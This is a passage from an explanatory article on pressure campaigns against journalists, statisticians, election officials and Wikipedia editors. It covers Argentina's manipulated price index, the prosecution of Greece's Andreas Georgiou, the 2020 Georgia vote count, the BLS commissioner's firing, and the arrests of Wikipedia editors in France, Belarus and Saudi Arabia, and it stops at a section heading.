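# Pressure campaigns against journalists, Wikipedia editors, statisticians and fact-checkers

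## Who keeps factual records, and when criticism becomes pressure

A factual record is a published statement of fact that other people rely on, such as a news report, an encyclopedia article, an official statistic or a map. A record-keeper is a person or institution that can write, correct or certify one. Records contain mistakes, and most attempts to change them are ordinary and useful. A pressure campaign is an organised attempt to change a record by threatening or harming its keeper, or offering rewards, instead of giving evidence. The means of pressure, or levers, are threats and abuse, unmasking, lawsuits or prosecution, dismissal or loss of funds, and bribery. Unmasking means finding out or publishing who is behind a pseudonym. Publishing private details to expose someone is also called doxxing.

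### Four kinds of record-keeper

A journalist writes a report and usually starts any correction. Editors can overrule the journalist, the owner can overrule the editors, and in some countries a court can order a retraction. Someone who wants a sentence removed may therefore go to the editors, the owner or a court instead of the journalist.

Statisticians are data stewards, as are election officials, weather services and the people who maintain maps. They control a figure, the method behind it and often its release date. A minister can dismiss them and a legislature can cut their budget. Outsiders can seldom repeat a census or rebuild a price index, so they may have no independent figure to check a false official one against.

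Fact-checkers publish verdicts on other people's claims but cannot change the claims themselves. A verdict has an effect only to the extent that readers, publishers and online platforms act on it. A funder can end fact-checkers' work without disputing any of their findings.

Volunteer editors, especially Wikipedia's, have the least formal position of the four groups. An editor can change almost any sentence in the encyclopedia within minutes, but almost anyone else can undo the edit.

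### How Wikipedia settles what stays

Wikipedia's software keeps the past versions of each article, along with the time of each change and the account that made it, so any editor can restore an older version. Each article has a talk page where editors argue over its wording. Editors choose administrators in a public vote, and administrators can lock or delete a page and block an account. They do not work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, and their role gives them no extra say over an article's content.

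Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, including many of the powerful ones. Sanger (2025), a co-founder of the site who became a critic of it, counted 833 administrators and complained that its leading groups are mostly anonymous. Only two of the 15 members of the Arbitration Committee, the panel that rules on the worst disputes, gave a first and last name on their user pages. The 49 CheckUser accounts, some of which belong to committee members, can look up the network address behind an account. This helps them find sock puppets, which are extra accounts that someone runs while pretending to be a different person.

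Sanger's complaint about accountability is reasonable, but pseudonyms also protect people. Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt (2017), in *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, interviewed Wikipedia editors who worried about their privacy and contributors to online projects who used the anonymity network Tor. The interviewees feared surveillance, among other risks. A threat to publish an editor's name can put serious pressure on someone with these fears.

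Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are certain that an unpublished claim is true. Whoever adds or restores a sentence must cite a source that directly supports it. Once an editor has done so in good faith, anyone who removes the sentence must name a specific fault, such as a weak source or one that does not support the claim. Where reliable sources disagree, the article should give each side its due weight.

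Wikipedia's rule that articles must rely on published sources makes its editors harder to pressure, but it also gives companies a reason to pressure newspapers. A company that objects to a sentence in an article gains little by giving editors its own account while a reliable news report contradicts it. If the newspaper rewrites the report, the editors lose their source for the sentence.

### From one event to an AI answer

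Suppose a pipeline bursts outside a small town, and a reporter for the regional paper writes that oil reached the river. A news agency rewrites the story for its subscribers. A Wikipedia editor adds the claim to the article on the pipeline company and cites the agency. A search engine displays the Wikipedia sentence above its results. An AI system then repeats it to someone who asks about the company, drawing on either its training data (the text it learned from before release) or retrieval (looking up current pages while it answers). The claim now appears in five places, all of which depend on the one reporter who saw the river.

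Several accounts can agree because they all rely on the same notebook. This is circular reporting, where a claim seems to have several independent sources but has only one. Wikipedia's policy prevents one form of it by barring editors from citing Wikipedia, or sites that copy it, as evidence for an article.

Wikipedia articles in all languages received an average of about 508 million views a day over the past decade, according to Pew Research Center. Web crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors added more than 88 billion views in 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are among the partners in the Wikimedia Foundation's service for companies that reuse its content, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia turns 25 with eyes on AI survival and tech partnerships*. Such companies use the content for search results and AI training.

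If the pipeline company faces a claim for damages, a lot of money may depend on the word "reached". It is easiest for the company to contest the word while one reporter controls it and nobody has copied it. After that, a correction has to be made in every copy.

### Telling pressure from a complaint

An error report gives the record-keeper evidence and leaves the decision to them. A complaint can be much harsher than that and still be fair. In May 2005 an unregistered editor, as a joke, wrote a Wikipedia biography that falsely described the American journalist John Seigenthaler as a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The text stayed up until September. Seigenthaler then attacked it in *USA Today* as character assassination, and the affair hurt Wikipedia's reputation for years. His complaint was fair because it would have had no basis if the biography had been accurate.

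The hoax itself was tampering, which means altering a record, or the instrument that produces it, without persuading or coercing the record's keeper. Someone who warms a thermometer to raise the official temperature is also tampering.

Lawsuits are harder to classify as criticism or pressure. Someone harmed by a false report may have no other remedy, and a court will at least look at the evidence. But a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is brought mainly to burden a critic with cost and delay. The claimant can lose in court and still get what it wanted if defending the suit uses up the critic's money.

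A demand is usually pressure if a record-keeper would have to take it seriously even if they knew it was wrong, because its force then comes from something other than evidence. This test doesn't depend on the sender's motive or on who is right. A demand for an accurate correction is pressure if a threat comes with it, and a well-sourced email is an error report even if the sender is greedy. The same correspondence can contain both. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026) recounts how gamblers who wanted a missile report reworded began with an argument from evidence and later made death threats.

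A case from Peru in the 1990s is easy to classify as pressure, because the accuracy of the news had no bearing on it. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, signed a contract with the owners of a television station, Channel 2. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reproduces its terms. For $500,000 a month, Montesinos could review each day's news programmes before they aired, and the channel needed his written approval to broadcast anything about election candidates.

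A dispute from November 2025 is harder to judge. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, told CNN that the "Gaza genocide" article fell short of the site's neutrality standard and had to change. On its talk page, he had proposed wording under which governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) points out that Wales has no special editing powers. One editor told him to "show your homework and argue your position".

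Wales's demand would have had a little force even with the evidence against it, because a co-founder on television draws attention that an ordinary editor cannot. The quarrel was also about how to weigh conflicting sources, so the evidence was itself in dispute. Still, on Wilmot's account Wales threatened nobody and offered nothing, and the editors felt free to refuse him, so his demand was criticism. The same demand from someone able to cut the site's funding or expose its editors would be much closer to pressure, so the test depends on who is speaking as well as on what they ask.

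### When pressure pays

For someone who wants money, a simple condition describes when a campaign is worth running:

(rise in the chance that the record changes) × (gain) > (cost of the campaign) + (chance of being caught) × (penalty)

This reasoning comes from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an economic account of crime in which a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. As an invented example, suppose a changed report is worth $100,000 to someone, a batch of threatening messages costs $500, and there is a 5% chance of a penalty equivalent to $200,000. The expected cost is $10,500, so the campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a change by more than 10.5 percentage points. Making the messages free lowers that threshold only to 10 points, while removing the risk of punishment instead lowers it to half a point. Cheaper messages therefore matter most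 when the police cannot reach the senders, because the messages are then their only cost.

Prediction markets can give strangers a direct financial stake in how a reporter describes an event. People on these exchanges trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and a report, map or instrument, called the resolution source, determines who gets paid. Opinion polls attract plenty of criticism, but as Vincent observes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, nobody loses money because a story about a poll uses one word instead of another.

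Threats and bribes also work better together than apart. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that offers an official a bribe and threatens punishment if the official refuses. The punishment can be violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign. An official with wage *w* who gives in receives the bribe *b* but loses *c* through conscience and the risk of discovery, ending up with *w + b − c*. An official who refuses suffers the punishment *p* and ends up with *w − p*. The official therefore gives in when *b ≥ c − p*, so each extra unit of threatened punishment reduces the bribe the group needs to offer by one unit.

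Groups with less to gain therefore also have reason to try to influence officials. In the model, the group pays just enough to tip the decision, which leaves the official with *w − p* either way, worse off than if the group had never appeared. Able people expect this and choose other work. Dal Bó and colleagues wrote about politicians, judges and bureaucrats, but the argument readily applies to the head of a statistics office. It applies to Wikipedia editors only by analogy, but they have no wage to give them a reason to stay when threats start.

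The condition fits political actors less well because their gain is often power, which has no agreed monetary value. Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month, while a majority in Congress cost him less than $300,000, and McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government. That is a sensible inference about what he feared, but nobody could have calculated the sums beforehand. He was also spending largely public money and bribing judges, so the usual penalties hardly applied until the government fell. A government may also punish one statistician to frighten the rest, whether or not the disputed figure changes. An analyst can always make such behaviour seem worthwhile by imagining a large enough gain, but the condition then fits every case and is useless for prediction.

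### Why the known cases mislead

Record-keepers who give in to pressure rarely admit it, because the admission would discredit both them and the record. Those who applied the pressure also want it kept quiet, since a compromised report is useful to them only while readers think it is independent. Known cases therefore over-represent people who refused.

In Peru, all five private broadcasters and a cable service took bribes or favours. The tabloid *El Tío* received $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article. The scale is known because Montesinos kept receipts and videotaped his meetings, and the tapes began to reach the public in 2000. Few people who corrupt the news keep such records, so similar corruption can stay hidden.

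The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether a pressure campaign succeeded, because attacks fall mainly on people who refuse to give in. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, Dal Bó and colleagues report, two mayors had been killed and 222 had resigned. A count of attacks alone would include the two killings but miss the 222 mayors who gave in to the threats. Successful pressure is harder to detect in journalism, because resignations are public but a softened sentence in a news report looks like ordinary editing.

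Evidence from Italy also suggests that a rise in attacks can be a sign that officials are resisting. *Plata y Plomo* used a regression discontinuity design, comparing Italian municipal governments just on either side of a cut-off at which officials' pay rises. The better-paid officials faced more criminal attacks. The study attributes this to their being less willing to serve criminal interests, and it found that they were also more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts.

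Some institutions publish partial counts of the demands they receive. The Wikimedia Foundation's transparency report includes requests to alter or remove content; The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, covered the 2025 release. The Foundation can count the demands that reach it, but not private messages to volunteers, or the volunteers who quietly stop editing after reading one.

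Failed attempts at pressure also go unrecorded, since many record-keepers must have deleted a threatening email and thought no more about it. The cases that become public tend to involve someone who refused, suffered enough to speak out and had somewhere to publish the story. These cases can show that a form of pressure exists and how people use it, but not what share of campaigns succeed.

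## Governments that punished their own statisticians and vote counters, from 2007

A government employs its statisticians and can dismiss or prosecute them, so it seldom needs to send them anonymous threats. Since 2007, officials have used these powers, or tried to, over an inflation rate in Argentina, a budget deficit in Greece, a vote count in the US state of Georgia and the American jobs figures. Only the Argentine number changed, though the people responsible for the numbers suffered in all four cases.

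### Argentina's price index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods from month to month. Staff at INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, collected prices from a list of shops. They kept the list secret because anyone who knew it could hold prices down in those shops alone. Guillermo Moreno, the trade secretary who policed prices for President Néstor Kirchner, wanted to see it. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, and the national director of statistics refused, and in January 2007 the government removed both. Beatriz Paglieri, a public servant close to Moreno, got Bevacqua's job, according to *Doubts on price data grow in Argentina* (2007). In GlobalCapital's *Argentina*, Bevacqua says she lost her post for disobeying orders to manipulate the data.

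A lower inflation index was worth a lot of money to the government. Wage agreements and government bonds both depended on INDEC's figures, according to MercoPress' *Kirchner claims there's a plot to hike inflation indexes* (2007). INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5%, while private estimates in MercoPress' *The inflation data no one understands* (2008) ran from 17% to 22%. On a 100-peso bond that rises with prices, the official rate added 8.50 pesos to the debt, instead of the 17 to 22 pesos implied by the private estimates.

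The union representing INDEC's staff called a strike in March 2007 over the "manipulation" of the index, and by the autumn the government had sacked between 13 and 19 people, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. Kirchner accused some employees of conspiracy. From then on, official inflation stayed close to 10% a year "almost religiously", according to *Intervención del Indec y manipulación del IPC, los mayores fracasos de Moreno*, El Cronista's retrospective on Moreno's career.

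Some provincial statistics offices, such as Mendoza's, went on publishing inflation rates well above the official national rate, as MercoPress (2008) reported. Consultancies made their own estimates, and Bevacqua started her own index. Any one of these could have been wrong, since a small survey may cover too few shops or the wrong ones. But the provincial offices had their own price collectors, so the figures did not all come from a single source. Separate surveys are unlikely to all err upward, so the official rate was probably too low.

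The government then targeted the people making private inflation estimates. It wrote to consultancies and to Bevacqua, citing a law against advertising that contains "inexactitudes". Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* notes that it also fined statisticians whose numbers contradicted INDEC's. To get around the fines, opposition members of Congress published an average of the private estimates without naming the firms that made them.

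The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2013) censured Argentina in February 2013 for failing to correct its inflation and GDP data. The IMF had never censured a member before, and the step could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. But the censure came six years after Bevacqua's removal, and the IMF could not calculate an Argentine price index itself. In December 2013 it was still setting deadlines for a new index.

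A new government took office in December 2015, brought Bevacqua back as INDEC's technical director and declared a national statistical emergency. LatinNews records that she lost the post on 16 February 2016. This time the dispute was over when to publish an index, and nobody asked her for a false figure. Bevacqua wanted eight months to prepare a sound index, and INDEC's new director, Jorge Todesca, wanted one sooner. Both confirmed this in El Cronista's *Todesca anunció un IPC para el segundo trimestre*, where Bevacqua conceded that she had not met the expectations of "political timing".

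A statistics office can't go back and collect past years' prices, so *Multivariate quantile regression* (2025), an econometric paper that uses Argentine data, replaces INDEC's price index with the city of Buenos Aires's for January 2007 to May 2016. The paper keeps INDEC's monthly measure of economic activity, which it treats as sound, although the IMF had censured Argentina over its GDP data as well as its price data.

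### The Greek deficit

A budget deficit is the gap between what a government spends and what it takes in, usually given as a share of GDP. The figure is open to dispute largely because statisticians must decide which public bodies count as part of the government, and including a loss-making state company makes the deficit larger. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took charge of Greece's new statistics authority, ELSTAT, in 2010. That November he published revised figures for 2006 to 2009, which raised the reported 2009 deficit from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%.

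Greece already relied on emergency loans whose terms included severe spending cuts. Georgiou's opponents accused him of inflating the deficit to justify the cuts. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted the figures, and Xafa (2025) points out in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that Greek governments validated them too. Xafa, an economist, is firmly on Georgiou's side, but the point is strong because the Greek state kept using the figures while its courts tried him.

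The courts convicted Georgiou of two offences, neither of which required his figures to be wrong. In 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty, as Social Science Space's *Greece’s Honest Statistician Pays Price for Ethics* (2017) reported. The breach was publishing the revised figures without putting them to a vote. Georgiou's lawyer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Courthouse News, that this was like being tried for a fatal road accident and convicted of not renewing a driving licence.

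The other offence was "simple slander", which in Greek law covered true statements that damage someone's reputation. The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) describes the two resulting cases. A criminal court gave Georgiou a suspended one-year sentence in 2016, which the Supreme Court later annulled. In a related civil suit, a court ordered him in 2017 to pay damages and publish large parts of the judgment as a public apology. An appeals court upheld that order in 2021, and the Supreme Court annulled the appeal decision in May 2023.

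The breach-of-duty case was about who decides a statistic. Xafa explains in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues* that the European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistics office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing figures. The rule is meant to prevent people with a stake in a figure from deciding it. If a majority could vote down a deficit figure, a government could control the result by appointing the majority. On this reading, the Greek court punished Georgiou for following the European rule.

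In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial. One failing, according to Xafa, was that the Greek courts had not asked the EU's Court of Justice what the code required. The ruling did not address the accuracy of the deficit figures. Greece challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023). By August 2025 the Greek Supreme Court had agreed to reopen the case, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). At the hearing on 19 September 2025, almost fifteen years after he published the figures, Georgiou was still trying to clear his name over not holding a vote.

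The code protected the deficit figure well but did much less to protect Georgiou. Because Greece had to report its deficit to Eurostat, a court in Athens could punish him but could not bring back the old figure. Any later head of ELSTAT who knows his story has a reason to consult ministers before publishing bad news.

### Georgia's vote count

In Georgia, counties count the ballots and the secretary of state certifies the statewide result. In November 2020 Joe Biden beat President Donald Trump there by 11,779 votes. Officials counted the votes three times, once by hand, and Biden won each time (Brumback, 2026, *Justice Department can keep 2020 ballots seized from Fulton County in Georgia*).

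On 2 January 2021 Trump telephoned Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, for more than an hour. *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, a chapter of the House January 6 Committee's report on the attempt to overturn the election, reconstructs the call. Trump made a series of baseless fraud claims, and the Georgia officials rebutted them one by one. He went beyond complaint when he said that Raffensperger was letting a crime happen and that this was "a big risk to you". He then said he wanted "to find 11,780 votes", one more than his losing margin. He also suggested there was nothing wrong with saying "that you've recalculated" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Raffensperger replied that Trump's data was wrong.

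Trump started from the total he wanted, whereas someone reporting an error would point to it and accept whatever total resulted from fixing it. Raffensperger later wrote that he took the call as a threat, and he had reason to, since Trump was head of the federal government and had just mentioned a criminal offence.

The committee estimated that Trump and his inner circle made at least 200 attempts to sway state legislators and election administrators in the two months after the election. The figure covers more than pressure in the strict sense, because it includes public condemnation as well as private demands, and more than half of the items in the committee's breakdown are social media posts. None of these attempts changed the certified result in Georgia.

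The officials suffered for refusing. Raffensperger's wife received a text in April 2021 that read "You and your family will be killed very slowly", and she stopped regular visits from two of her grandchildren, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Republican legislators removed Raffensperger as chair of the State Election Board, and a 2024 law took him off the board altogether, as ABC News' *Trump-friendly panel shapes Georgia's election rules at long, often chaotic meetings* reported. In May 2026 he came third in the Republican primary for governor with 140,085 votes, about 15%, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2026). His former deputy Gabriel Sterling, who had publicly warned that the threats would get someone killed, came fourth in the race to succeed him as secretary of state. Voters can reject a candidate for any reason, so these defeats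 are not pressure, but another Republican official could easily take them as a warning.

Trump received no legal penalty for the call. A grand jury in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, indicted him and 18 others in August 2023 in a case that the call helped prompt, according to Michigan Public (2025). An appeals court disqualified the district attorney over her relationship with a member of the prosecution team. Her replacement dropped the case in November 2025, and a judge dismissed it the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Election Interference Case in Georgia Tossed by Judge* (2025) reported.

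In January 2026 FBI agents investigating the 2020 election seized hundreds of boxes of ballots and other records from Fulton County, Georgia. NPR (2026) found that the affidavit behind the search warrant left out findings by state investigators that undercut many of the suspicions in it. A federal judge called the seizure "certainly not perfect" but let the government keep the ballots. By July the FBI had 260 analysts running records checks, according to an internal memo cited in *FBI presses ahead with probe of Georgia's 2020 election* (Groves, 2026).

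The Justice Department also demanded the names and personal contact details of everyone who had worked on the county's 2020 election, including volunteers. Its lawyers called this a normal step towards finding witnesses. The county replied that the demand would scare people away from election work. Judge William Ray rejected the demand in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rejects Justice Department attempt to get names of 2020 election workers* (2026). He reasoned that the names could not lead to a prosecution for any crime in the 2020 election because the time limit for charging one had long expired. In late November a state judge ordered the county to give digital copies of the records to the State Election Board, where Trump's allies hold a majority, and then suspended the order during an appeal, according to ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County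 to give 2020 election records* (2026).

### The American jobs figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. She told an audience the following month that the official notice, a short email from the White House, came as a complete surprise (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Bureau of Labor Statistics Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired*).

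Trump based his case against her on the revisions. Every month the bureau asks a large sample of employers how many people are on their payroll. Many reply late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate without them and revises it in each of the next two monthly reports as more replies arrive. It also recalculates its seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as Christmas hiring. Once a year it checks the whole series against tax records that cover nearly every employer.

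Suppose that 600 of 1,000 equally large firms reply on time and report that their payrolls grew by 0.1%. The other 400 reply a month later and report no growth, which brings growth across all 1,000 firms down to 0.06%. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs, so the bureau would first estimate a gain of 159,000 jobs and then revise it to about 95,000. The revision of about 64,000 jobs would come entirely from the late replies, without any firm changing its answer.

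The headline figure is a small difference between two very large totals, so revisions to it look dramatic. Removing 258,000 jobs lowered the estimated total for June by about 0.16%. The first estimate was a very good measure of total US employment but a poor measure of jobs added since April.

Trump wrote that the July numbers were "rigged" to make Republicans and himself look bad, as quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He also said that McEntarfer had "faked" figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires top labor statistics official after weak jobs report*. He gave no evidence for either charge. The institute responds that the bureau runs independently of the Labor Department and that career civil servants conduct and analyse the surveys. The commissioner is the only political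 appointee among them. The second charge also fits badly with the bureau's announcement in August 2024 that it had probably overstated employment by 818,000 jobs, which was awkward news for Harris during the campaign.

Large revisions are a fair reason to ask whether the survey needs more money or quicker replies. They are weak evidence of fraud, because anyone faking the first figure would have little reason to publish the correction.

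Senators of both parties, including JD Vance and Marco Rubio, had voted to confirm McEntarfer in 2024, according to *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support* (Hussein and Olson, 2025). Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A long-serving deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked there since 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that the bureau had that morning published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau had also reported job losses in several months since she was fired.

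The data did get worse in other ways. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Shortages of money and staff led it to collect fewer consumer prices and to stop publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown left the United States without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history, and without monthly inflation rates for October and November. Mutikani traces these losses to years of low funding, the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025 and the shutdown, so most of them would probably have happened even if McEntarfer had stayed in charge. The missing figures also do less harm than false ones would, because everyone can see that they are missing.

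Evidence that the dismissal damaged trust is weaker. Private economists said they worried about the bureau's data afterwards. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said Matsumoto's appointment left her "much less worried" than Antoni's nomination had. These are specialists' opinions and don't show what the public thinks. The evidence is stronger in Argentina, because researchers there stopped using the official index and found another.

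### Why only the Argentine number changed

When Argentina's government replaced Bevacqua, most of her colleagues left with her and new people took over the technical work, according to El Cronista. In Washington, Trump replaced the commissioner. The bureau also lost many experienced staff to layoffs and resignations and never published some figures, but a career official ran it for the next year and it kept publishing unwelcome numbers.

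The outcome also depended on whether anyone outside the government's reach could confirm the original figure. Georgia's officials could recount paper ballots by hand, and Eurostat could confirm Greece's figures. The Argentines who rebuilt the price index could show that INDEC's version was false, but they had no authority to replace it, and wages and bonds continued to follow the official rate. A falsified American jobs series would conflict with the tax records that employers file with the states. The annual check against those records would expose the gap unless the government falsified them too.

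American statisticians have weaker legal protection than the European code provides. Commissioners usually serve four-year terms, but the president can fire them, according to PBS News' *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*. The staff below them have had stronger job protection. The Trump administration now plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, which unions say would make them easier to fire and replace with loyalists. Groshen fears that the administration will include the statistical agencies, although their staff produce numbers rather than make policy. If it does, a president could remove the people who calculate the jobs figures as well as the commissioner who approves them, which is much closer to what happened at INDEC in 2007.

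## Wikipedia editors arrested, sued and unmasked, from 2013

A government that objects to a Wikipedia article can look for an editor who lives on its territory. It cannot dismiss editors, because it doesn't employ them, and most foreign courts have little power over the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that could delete the article. French intelligence looked for such an editor in 2013, and Belarus and Saudi Arabia have since imprisoned editors. In India and Portugal, private plaintiffs have asked courts to make the Foundation identify editors.

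### The French radio station

Pierre-sur-Haute is a hilltop military radio station in central France that might relay an order to fire the country's nuclear weapons. French Wikipedia had an article on it from 2009. In June 2010 the defence ministry complained to the DCRI, the domestic intelligence service, that the article revealed classified details.

The Interior Ministry later described the affair in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale (*Question écrite n° 23896*). Prosecutors opened an inquiry in 2010 and asked the American authorities to help identify the author. The Americans refused because the legal period for keeping the data had passed, and the inquiry ended. Prosecutors ordered a second inquiry in January 2013, after the defence ministry found more sensitive material online.

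In March the DCRI asked the Foundation to delete the article. The Foundation asked which passages were secret, got no answer and refused. Much of the article came from a publicly available online documentary that a local television station had made in 2004 with the French Air Force's help.

The DCRI then summoned Rémi Mathis, the president of Wikimedia France, an association that supports Wikipedia but does not host it. Mathis hadn't written the article, but he was an administrator with the power to delete it, he lived in France, and he had already refused the DCRI once, in February. EDRi's *French intelligence wants Wikipedia to delete online content* (2013) is therefore not quite right to call him a "random volunteer". When summoned, he gave in. Tech Monitor reported that Wikimedia France condemned the DCRI's "bullying and coercive methods". The ministry gave parliament a similar account,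 saying that Mathis risked police custody for complicity in revealing a defence secret, that he "consented" to delete the article, and that none of this infringed freedom of expression.

An editor in Switzerland soon restored the article. It had more than 120,000 views over the weekend of 6 and 7 April and was briefly the most-read page on French Wikipedia. That August, Jimmy Wales named Mathis Wikipedian of the Year.

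France had a legitimate interest in protecting its nuclear communications, and the ministry may have been right that some detail in the article was secret. The ministry's complaint was that the article was accurate. But forcing one administrator to delete a page achieves little when hundreds of others can restore it. The deletion attracted readers because Mathis announced that he had deleted the page at the authorities' request. If he had quietly cut one paragraph instead, probably few people would have noticed.

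### Belarus and Russia

On 11 March 2022 Belarusian police in Minsk detained Mark Bernstein, who edited Russian Wikipedia's articles on the invasion of Ukraine. People had accused him online of breaking Russia's new war-censorship laws. A court gave him 15 days for disobeying police officers. The authorities kept him in custody afterwards, and in June a court sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom, which resembles parole, for organising actions that "grossly violate public order". The sentence should have ended in 2025. The Belarusian courts, like the Greek courts that convicted Andreas Georgiou, did not need to show that anything the defendant had published was false.

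In other Belarusian cases, the authorities cited specific edits. In April 2022 a court sentenced Pavel Pernikaŭ to two years in a penal colony for "discrediting the Republic of Belarus" in two Wikipedia edits about political repression and an article for a human rights website. He left the colony in August 2023. In November 2025 prosecutors in Minsk announced that a university lecturer had been sentenced to two years for 25 edits made since 2020, on subjects such as elections and the state symbols. The newspaper *Nasha Niva* identified him as the editor known as Kazimier Lachnovič. He was among 250 political prisoners whom Belarus freed in March 2026 after talks with the United States.

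The count of 25 edits shows a drawback of Wikipedia's public edit history. Editors use the history to undo tampering, but prosecutors can also use it as a dated list of everything an account has written. Police then need only identify the person behind the account.

Belarusian police also detained two long-serving administrators, Volha Sitnik and Maksim Lepushenka, in the spring of 2025. A court sentenced Lepushenka to restricted freedom that August. Human rights groups recognise Sitnik as a political prisoner, but the charges in her criminal case are not public. Officials have announced very little about such cases since September 2024, so there may be others.

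Some Belarusian editors say the arrests have not changed the content of articles. Volunteers suspended detained colleagues' administrator rights so that nobody could force them to use those rights. They also hid the usernames of people who edit military and political articles, even from the edition's administrators. But many editors have stopped writing about politics or stopped editing altogether. Most of the damage from the arrests may therefore be in articles that nobody wrote or updated, which edit logs don't record.

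Russia has put more pressure on institutions. A week after the invasion of Ukraine began, its media regulator threatened to block Wikipedia, and Russian courts have since fined the Wikimedia Foundation for refusing to delete material about the war. The Foundation's servers and staff are abroad, so the Russian volunteers' association, Wikimedia RU, was an easier target. Its director, Stanislav Kozlovsky, said in December 2023 that Moscow State University had made him resign because the government was about to declare him a "foreign agent". The association then closed. Because Kozlovsky had an employer, the government could put pressure on him through his job, much as it could with a statistician.

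### Saudi Arabia

In July 2020, Saudi authorities arrested Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, both doctors and volunteer administrators of Arabic Wikipedia. The case attracted no international attention until 2022. The Specialised Criminal Court, which Saudi Arabia set up to try terrorism cases, sentenced al-Sofiani to eight years and Khalid to five. An appeal court then raised Khalid's sentence to 32 years. Later rulings cut it to 25 years in 2023 and 14 in September 2025, and a court upheld the 14-year sentence in February 2026, according to the University of York's *NGOs call for immediate release of Saudi Wikipedian Osama Khalid* (2026). Al-Sofiani was freed in March 2025 in a wave of releases that the government did not explain. Khalid is due out in 2034.

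The charges are uncertain. *Saudi Arabia* (2023), a joint statement by the Washington human rights group DAWN and the Beirut digital rights group SMEX, relies on unnamed sources for the two charges usually quoted, "swaying public opinion" and "violating public morals". It also dates the men's sentencing to the summer of 2020 and their arrest to that September, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. In *Doctor, Wikipedian and digital rights activist, Saudi Arabia*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, describes the charges as undisclosed.

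It is also unclear how much of the case was about Wikipedia. PEN America's *Ziyad Al-Sofiani* notes that both men reportedly edited pages about Loujain al-Hathloul, a women's rights activist, and other dissidents, and that this may have contributed to their arrests. In 2012 Khalid started the Wikipedia page on al-Ha'ir, the prison where he is now serving his sentence. He campaigned against censorship on his blog and on Twitter, and in 2013 wrote an article opposing government plans to monitor encrypted messaging. This activism could also have brought him to the attention of the Saudi authorities.

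DAWN and SMEX also claimed that the Saudi government had recruited Wikipedia administrators as agents. In December 2022 the Foundation banned 16 editors in the Middle East and North Africa, saying that some had "close connections with external parties" and had coordinated their edits to help those parties. DAWN and SMEX first said that all 16 were Saudis working for the government. The Foundation replied that its investigation had not found this, according to AFP's *Wikimedia disputes activist claims of Saudi 'infiltration'* (2023). DAWN then reduced its claim to at least nine people in Saudi Arabia, seven of them senior administrators. It cited edits that promoted the crown prince's projects and others that softened the account of the government's treatment of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist Saudi agents murdered in 2018.

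The Foundation's denial is narrow, since it has never named the "external parties". DAWN's evidence is not strong either, because volunteers can make flattering edits without being asked. If DAWN is right, the Saudi government was using both parts of the "silver or lead" model, rewarding editors who cooperated and imprisoning those who did not.

### What the Foundation knows about an editor

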